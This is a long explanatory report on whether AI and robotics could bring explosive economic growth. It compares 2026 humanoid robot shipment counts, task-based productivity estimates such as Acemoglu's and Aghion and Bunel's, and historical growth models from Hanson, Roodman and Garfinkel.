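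A population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, which suggests that physics allows complex machines to reproduce very fast. But flies grow on ready-made food, whereas building robots requires refining steel and making chips first.

Binder's estimate has the firmest basis, but it assumes that AI can already do any job a person can, which is the point in dispute. The tables show how fast the machinery could multiply after that, but not when AI will be that capable. Growth would also be slower starting from today's factories. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

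A sevenfold rise takes a little under three doublings, so once the automated economy was large, physical output could match the twentieth century's rise in about three years at Binder's top rate, or seven at the slowest rate in the table. GDP might rise much less. Farming, for example, shrank to less than 1% of American GDP as it became more productive. At the top rate, the economy also makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, with little left for households. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output.

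### Robots in late 2026

No robot industry yet comes close to reproducing itself. Even the number of humanoids shipped is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three counts for the first half of the year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth, from the market research firm IDC. The highest count comes from a speech by Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry group, reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

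| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng's industry group, China only | over 40,000 |

Analysts probably disagree partly because they define humanoids differently. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that leads the market, sells full-size, half-size and wheeled models, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The counts also depend on whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold. Unitree, AgiBot's largest rival, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. But the number built is only about 10% above the number sold, while the highest count in the table is twice the lowest, so timing alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.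 Analysts also disagree about the same companies in the same months. Counterpoint puts Unitree's shipments for the half-year at more than 7,000 robots, and IDC puts them at roughly 5,000.

The 40,000 figure is the hardest to accept because the report behind it did not disclose its counting method. AgiBot's own records fit the lower counts better. The company had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is close to the 19,500 reached by adding IDC's figure of about 5,200 for 2025 (CGTN, 2026) to Counterpoint's figures of about 14,300 for the first nine months of 2026. If Zhang's total is right, other makers must have shipped some 30,000 robots in six months, well over twice what Counterpoint found.

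Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of the year, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In August the firm had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. Reaching that would take about 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than the 16,000 shipped in the third.

Most of these robots do not do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put more than 60% of shipments in entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. About 4,000 robots worldwide went to manufacturing and logistics combined. IDC found that 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, down from 83.8% a year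 earlier. The average price fell over the same year from about $37,000 to just under $30,000.

Humanoids at work mostly carry, sort and inspect things in places people have arranged for them. UBTECH's Walker S robots have also assembled parts on trial production lines, and AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car components. Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their pharmacy robot project from trial to regular operation. In December, Ethan Qi of Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as mainly experimental, according to Infox.ru. The leading American makers were further behind in 2025. Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics had shipped only tens of units, and Tesla was still testing its robot internally, according to IT Brief Australia.

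Ordinary factory robots are far more numerous. About 5 million were in use in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects yearly installations to grow about 7% a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029. Many are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so not all of them are AI robots.

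Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, but in small fleets. A recall that Waymo, the largest American operator, filed with the US road-safety regulator in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles. The fleet has probably grown since, but the world's carmakers produce roughly 100 million cars a year.

### From 50,000 robots a year to a billion

A billion humanoids would be roughly as many as the people who now work in industry. If makers ship 50,000 in the first year and yearly output then grows at a rate *g*, the total after *n* years is:

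total = 50,000 × ((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1) / *g*

If output doubles every year, the total number of robots passes one billion after about 14 years, around 2040. If output grows by 50% a year, this takes about 23 years, until the late 2040s. Wear makes little difference, because most robots in a fast-growing stock are new. If each robot lasted only five years, the total would reach one billion a few weeks later in the first case and about four months later in the second.

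| Growth a year | Years to one billion | Growth at a similar rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | American aircraft production, 1940–1944 |
| 50% | 23 | |
| 36% | 29 | American car production, 1900–1920 |
| 27% | 36 | World solar capacity since 1976 |
| 11% | 74 | Factory robot installations in 2025 |
| 9% | 87 | Tractors on American farms, 1920–1950 |

American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output four times in four years. The government paid whatever the aircraft cost, and car companies turned whole plants over to making them. Reaching a billion robots would take about fourteen doublings in a row, and private buyers would have to want the robots for most of that time.

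The number of cars grew for longer. American production rose from about 4,000 in 1900 to 1.9 million in 1920, but the world's stock of motor vehicles did not pass one billion until around 2010. Tractors spread even more slowly, from about 250,000 on American farms in 1920 to 3.4 million in 1950, although farmers had an obvious use for them.

Solar power is the best precedent for the number of doublings. Installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, and the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, or about 20% with each doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest robots could follow the same curve, with costs falling by 97.5% by the time factories make a billion a year. That would cut the cost of a $30,000 robot to about $750, which seems very low for a machine full of motors, batteries and sensors. Binder, who compares humanoids with cars, expects them to cost tens of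 thousands of dollars even if they are made in the same numbers as cars.

IDC expects robot shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030, according to Koetsier, which is close to the fastest row of the table. Yearly doubling from 50,000 would give 800,000, while yearly growth of 50% would give about 250,000, so shipments in 2030 should show which path robots are on. Neither path requires robots to build robots by then. Later growth probably would, because yearly output has to reach several hundred million, several times the number of cars that factories now make. The weight of material is less of an obstacle, since a car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid.

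### Obstacles and replies

Human hands are still far better than robot hands at most jobs. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder replies that the hardware has been good enough for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers. Engineers can also change the job, for example by fixing a drill to a robot's arm so that it doesn't need a hand.

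In those older examples, though, a person controlled the machine. Binder expects AI that can do every remote job to control machines as well as a person can, because some of those jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. But by Binder's own account, AI was producing original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics by August 2026, while robots had progressed only to folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

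Reliability may be harder than dexterity. A robot that places a part correctly 99% of the time still makes ten mistakes in a shift of 1,000 parts, and somebody has to notice and correct them. Slowness matters less. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. At a quarter of human speed, and idle half the time, it would take about eleven months, still an excellent investment. But if it needs a full-time minder on the same wage, it never pays for itself. We can't tell from shipment counts whether customers are getting robots that need minders.

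Parts would run short early in a boom. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. This would slow the boom for its first few years but not limit it permanently, because an automated industry would also make machine tools.

Copper is the clearest case of a mineral limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold, using only solar panels, would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known reserves and estimated resources total 6.6 billion tons. They note that ordinary rock contains vastly more, but at its average concentration miners would have to process about 17,000 tons of rock for each ton of copper. A sevenfold increase in energy use would need only about 1.4 billion tons on the same assumptions. A copper shortage could therefore prevent the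 most extreme versions of the industrial explosion, but it would not necessarily prevent society from changing more than it did in the twentieth century.

Energy is less of a problem in the long run than in the first decade. People use the equivalent of about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but power stations take years to build. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double about every two years.

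Permits and safety rules could delay all of this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse leave permits out of their factory example. But they and Binder argue that the rewards would be so large that some country would allow the robots and soon outproduce the rest. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder's yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Rules would probably slow robots most in homes, hospitals and streets, where they can hurt people, and least in factories with no people inside.

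The competition argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a lasting agreement among all the countries able to build the robots. Such an agreement would stop the expansion without any collapse. Binder thinks the temptation to break it would never fade, but input-output tables can't support that prediction about politics.

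## The case that the change will be slower and smaller

AI could change society slowly even if no government held it back. Companies, professions and public bodies take years to change how they work, and better software does not necessarily speed this up. Most people who make this argument expect AI to keep improving but doubt that its effects on society will grow as quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

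The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that shapes its own future.

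According to *AI as Normal Technology*, a new technology passes through four stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan gave an example of each in a World Bank talk of the same name.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
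| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Extreme personalisation |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption can also slow invention, because researchers learn from how people use each product. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

A company can add a new model overnight to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how much people use the model and what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

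Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many organisations to act together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI rarely speeds up the bottlenecks in a job. Earlier technology has already sped up much of that work, and what remains slow is often slow because of regulation or other outside limits. Competition can also cancel gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many filings, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

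None of this requires AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. Their one prediction about ability is that AI will far surpass skilled people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, as it does at chess. Mathematics may already be another exception, given the original proofs Binder described.

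They gave no growth rate or probabilities. If AI left American growth at about 2% a year, as electricity and the internet did, the change would only match the twentieth century's. But "decades" could also describe a sevenfold rise in income over 50 years, which would be twice as fast as the twentieth century's rise.

### The 2026 restatement

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still think AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed self-improving AI in the original essay because they thought self-improvement could not remove obstacles outside the AI system. In a footnote to their guide, they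 acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself.

Kapoor and colleagues sort people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. They think many AI chief executives see the potential but ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. They say defenders of existing professions and rules see the obstacles but treat present institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

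Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about trials, but go on to ask what hinders testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently.

The slow forecast therefore depends on politics. A country that reformed its drug trials, building rules and professional licences could move much faster than the history of electricity suggests. If it refused, the change could stay small for a long time without anything resembling a collapse.

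Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap lasts, the enormous increase in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would be useful in far fewer fields. But these are first results, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

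### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may come gradually at first but argues that this does not mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. AI might differ because, unlike an electric motor, it can help with the reorganisation by drafting new procedures, writing the software that connects it to a company's records, and teaching the staff to use it. Aschenbrenner expected companies to be able to take on AI much like a remote employee, with little reorganisation. New companies built around AI could also take customers from older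 ones that were slow to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed one source of delay, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* estimates that this made diffusion only slightly faster. The reply to them is strongest for work that one company controls from start to finish, such as writing software, and much weaker where a court or regulator sets the timetable or where doctors must wait to see whether a patient recovers.

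### Adding up the savings task by task

Economists have tried to put a number on the effect of AI by treating the economy as a long list of tasks. In 2024 Acemoglu published the most influential low estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The method rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives the effect of many small savings on the economy's total productivity. Multiplying four numbers gives the gain in total factor productivity:

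gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu assumed AI would affect tasks worth 20% of GDP and that 23% of those tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so that total would fall by about 14.4%. A 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the economy is a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

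In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two results.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
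| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Each input differs by a factor of three at most, but the differences compound when the inputs are multiplied. The share of tasks affected accounts for nearly half of the gap, measured proportionally. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu took that share from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, and the 23% from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues. Svanberg's study covered computer vision, which is a doubtful guide to what companies find worth automating with language models.

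At 2% growth a year, income takes about 100 years to rise sevenfold. Adding Acemoglu's yearly gain would cut that to about 97 years, and adding Aghion and Bunel's would cut it to about 75, if the gains lasted. Neither estimate covers more than ten years, and growth without AI might fall below 2%. Only Acemoglu's figure clearly implies a change no larger than the twentieth century's. Aghion and Bunel's gain would produce a larger change if it continued, but at a far slower pace than a century's worth of change in a decade.

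Aghion and Bunel also separately calculated a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year from past technological revolutions. Other estimates are closer to theirs. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains for 65 American industries and estimated up to 0.9 points a year overall. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts.

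Both 2024 papers are now out of date on what AI can do, but Acemoglu's estimate is still low. In June 2026 he expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with 5% of tasks profitably automated in the near term, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and doubted that this was near. A few weeks later he signed "We Must Act Now", which is cautious enough to be compatible with his estimate.

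### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out the value of, for example, a medicine that nobody could make before. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claimed to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but excluded the most important ways AI could affect it. Acemoglu himself told Lichtenberg that AI that lets workers do new things would be a better route to large gains than AI that speeds up existing work.

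The twentieth century shows how much such a calculation can miss. An economist in 1900 who correctly foresaw that machines would replace nearly all American farm workers would have calculated a saving of at most 38% of the country's labour. But income per person rose roughly six- or sevenfold over the century. The rest of that increase came from cheaper production elsewhere in the economy and from goods that did not exist in 1900.

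The arithmetic also limits how large a gain the method can estimate. A cost saving can't exceed 100%, so even if AI did every task in the economy for free, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of only 57%. No inputs could produce a sevenfold rise. The method works for small changes, so a low estimate from it is weak evidence that the change will be small.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project that AI will raise productivity on affected tasks by 175%. Multiplying this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, some thirty times Acemoglu's figure. But the calculation does not separately discount for tasks that are not worth automating. A 175% rise in output per hour is also equivalent to a 64% fall in cost per unit of output, and using that figure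 instead gives a gain of only about 7%. The paper acknowledges that it assumes a fixed set of tasks.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model allows for new tasks, workers who have to change occupation, and some effect of AI on research. They ran three scenarios with it and did not assign probabilities to them.

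| Scenario | Effect on GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

The modest result is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. At that rate, income per person would rise sevenfold in about 14 years if the population stayed level. Counting tasks can therefore produce fast or slow forecasts, depending mostly on how much work AI takes over, how widely companies use it, and how much it saves on each task.

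Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises output per worker by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down. This finding supports the slower view, but Korinek and colleagues think the figure is probably too low, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

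### The cost of checking

Output per hour in the United States grew by roughly 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, then slowed again. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argued that the country would be lucky to get the same growth from AI. Computers and the internet made it faster to calculate and to find information, and people could generally rely on the results. AI produces work that looks finished but may contain plausible errors, so somebody with the relevant knowledge has to check it, which Frey calls the "verification tax".

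Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a court filing. If AI drafts it in a minute and checking takes four hours, the lawyer can produce about two and a half times as many filings. Faster AI would add almost nothing, because nearly all the time is spent checking. If checking takes twelve hours, the lawyer would finish sooner by writing the filing alone.

Frey cites evidence that AI helps with some work and hinders other work. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14% on average, in a job with standardised tasks and answers that were easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a filing with invented citations, which its opponents found before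 its own reviewers did.

The programmers in that trial used tools from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the AI of late 2026. The amount of checking needed also depends on how often AI is wrong. Managers check only a sample of a reliable employee's work, or the parts where a mistake would be serious, and they could treat a reliable AI the same way. A second AI could also do some of the checking.

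Accountability is harder to automate. Somebody has to answer for a court filing, a diagnosis or a bridge design, and Frey expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to adapt more slowly than companies release models. He also warns that companies which stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts will later be short of people able to check the machines. The burden of checking would then grow just as companies produced more work that needed it. Frey is probably right about the next few years in law and medicine. In the longer run, his argument holds only if AI stays unreliable or the law keeps requiring a human check.

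### What people would want more of

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle considered what the extra production from AI would be for, while most studies focus on how much more people could produce. In her view, growth comes from solving unsolved problems that people care about, and a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply.

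Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to fall as its output becomes cheap. Her best example is artificial light. Between the mid-nineteenth century and the late twentieth, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Light became more than 20,000 times cheaper, but people did not buy 20,000 times as much of it for every room. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, though the modern economy could not exist without either. Coyle predicts that value will shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

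This is a good objection to forecasts that simply multiply today's output. If legal memos cost nothing, people will not want a hundred times as many, and the saving can't exceed what they used to spend on memos. The objection is weaker against forecasts of a large rise in income. American farming shrank to less than 1% of GDP while the country grew far richer, because the people who left the farms made other things that people wanted. AI could likewise be a small sector of an economy seven times as rich.

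Coyle grants that AI's potential for discovery is "clearly immense", and that it might greatly speed up progress in health, materials and energy. Many of the unsolved problems people care about most are in those fields. An effective treatment for dementia, unlike a cheaper spreadsheet, would be something new that people want. Her argument therefore supports a modest forecast if AI mostly makes existing office work cheaper, but a much larger change if it supplies many new treatments and materials, provided that doctors can test the treatments and factories can make the materials.

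## Whether past accelerations make another one likely

No frontier economy has grown by 20 or 30% a year. People who expect AI to bring such growth reply that growth has sped up enormously before, and that 2% a year would once have seemed just as strange.

### Two readings of the record

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. World output, measured over a far longer period, has grown faster and faster. Halperin estimates that it once took about 100,000 years to double and now takes about 35. Halperin thinks a forecast of future growth depends mostly on which of these two records the forecaster trusts.

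The two records aren't directly comparable, however, because world output also rises with population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so better farming mainly increased the population. Total output could therefore accelerate for thousands of years while ordinary incomes hardly moved.

Forecasters rarely change their minds after hearing the other side. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 5% and the median expert at 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the opposing case,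 and their views did not converge either. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people with their initial beliefs.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of history into "growth modes". Within each mode, output doubles at a steady rate.

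| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145-fold |

If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's estimates of when that mode would begin range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes have in common. In a later abstract, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

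In this account, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and keeps growing at that rate until it dominates. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Output eventually grew as fast as the number of journals. AI computing could be a similar early sign, but Hanson noted that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

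Two jumps are a very small sample, and growth in the industrial mode has not matched Hanson's formula. The formula implies that the economy should approach the table's 6.3-year doubling time gradually, with output doubling about every 13 years by 2020. Output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson also tested the formula on data up to 1900, and it predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the next century. The figures Hanson used, which come from DeLong, show a 37-fold rise, while Bolt and van Zanden's data show a 16-fold rise. These estimates differ so much that even the twentieth century is a weak test of the formula.

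### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models growth as one continuous acceleration instead of a series of separate modes. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when Roodman puts world output at $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019. On the curve that fits the data best, the economy's percentage growth rises with its size, so output reaches infinity on a particular date. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, but an explosion remained all but certain in the model, with a median date of 2047.

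Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, and does not believe output will become infinite. An earlier projection shows the risk of extrapolating from such curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

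Roodman also checked how well the model could predict each period from the years before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, so the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier trend. All four data points since 1990 were surprisingly low. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a very crude check that put the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, so the apparent break may depend on the method. The recent shortfall matters more for a forecast because it comes from the best and most recent data.

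### People, ideas and more people

A curve can't explain why growth sped up. The usual explanation, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in 1993, is a loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. In its simplest form, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

growth rate of output = *k* × *Y*

*Y* is world output and *k* is a constant. When output doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, which is why output in such models reaches infinity in a finite time.

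Ideas can make growth accelerate because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plough. In Roodman's example, an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills over a generation, which doubles output. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples, and reinvesting that larger output allows everything to triple in the next generation, which raises output ninefold. If technology instead improves at a fixed rate, as the economist Robert Solow assumed in the 1950s, growth doesn't explode.

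The loop broke at its last step when families began to have fewer children as countries industrialised and grew richer, so the extra output raised incomes instead of population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that growth theory and this fall in birth rates together explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, growth did not keep rising after 1880 because new ideas were getting harder to find, so a growing population could keep growth steady but not speed it up. In that case, the 2% rate would be a temporary balance between these two forces and would fade if the number of researchers stopped growing.

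AI workers could restore the missing step, because a company can use extra output to buy chips, run more copies of an AI model on them, and have the copies develop new ideas and make more chips. Copying a trained model requires only the computers to run it, while raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, and people don't decide to have more children just because the economy needs researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that growth could speed up even without new ideas, through the loop behind an industrial explosion.

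The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is all capital, including AI. If *α* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If *α* is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth eventually fades. This is good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite growth, but it does not rule out a very large burst of growth. With *α* at 0.95, and ignoring wear, capital could grow a thousandfold before its growth rate fell by 30%.

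In a summary for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson cautiously estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring explosive growth this century. This combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so the first number now looks low. The second depends on how the economy would respond, which remains uncertain even as AI models improve.

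### Doubts about the ancient data

Both Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve use estimates of output from thousands of years before anyone recorded it. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the figures in Kremer's paper for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel agreed that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. A single shift from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does, and the most reliable datasets count slightly against a long acceleration. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration when one of its main parameters is estimated from newer data.

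In a long reply beneath Garfinkel's essay, a commenter accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. If the estimate of world population in the year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration after that date could vanish. But poor data can't count against a long acceleration either, and the commenter points out that growth rose gradually after 1500, when the records improve. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark describes a more sudden change in England, where growth in economic efficiency rose from close to zero to nearly 1% a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. Simple economic models still fail to explain this rise.

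Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to Garfinkel in *A note on historical economic growth*. He argued that even if history consists of separate growth modes, a faster one could still follow, so this view weakens the case for a future explosion but doesn't refute it. He also acknowledged that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a pattern. If Garfinkel is right, history contains one well-documented acceleration, which shows that growth rates can change greatly but isn't enough to estimate how likely another acceleration is.

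### How big a jump the Industrial Revolution was

The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. In its strongest years, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London, Britain's total output grew by 2.3% a year, according to *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026). US output grew by an average of 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2025.

The acceleration during the Industrial Revolution looks far more dramatic as a multiple than in percentage points. British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly fifteen times as fast. Fifteen times today's 2% would be 30%. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that this comparison is misleading. When the Industrial Revolution began, years with ten times the long-run average growth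 were fairly common because that took growth of only 0.7%. Ten times today's average would be 20%, and years like that are much rarer.

Clancy therefore compared the jump with the standard deviation of yearly growth, which measures how much growth usually differs from its average. To use invented numbers, suppose the standard deviation in the old economy was 5 percentage points. A lasting rise of 0.95 points was then about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is now 4 points, a fifth of it is about 0.8 points, which would take growth from 2% to 2.8%. Clancy's result from the real data is also about 2.8% a year in frontier economies.

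If income per person kept growing at 2.8% a year, it would still rise sevenfold in about 71 years and nearly sixteenfold in a century. The total change would be larger than the twentieth century's, but much slower than a century of change in a decade.

Clancy is right that multiples are a poor guide when the starting figure is close to zero. Halperin's rough history starts from 0.01% a year, so the rise to 1% is a hundredfold jump, but nobody alive at the time would have noticed the difference between 0.01% and 0.07%. Adding the British rise of 0.95 points to today's 2% instead gives about 3%, close to Clancy's answer.

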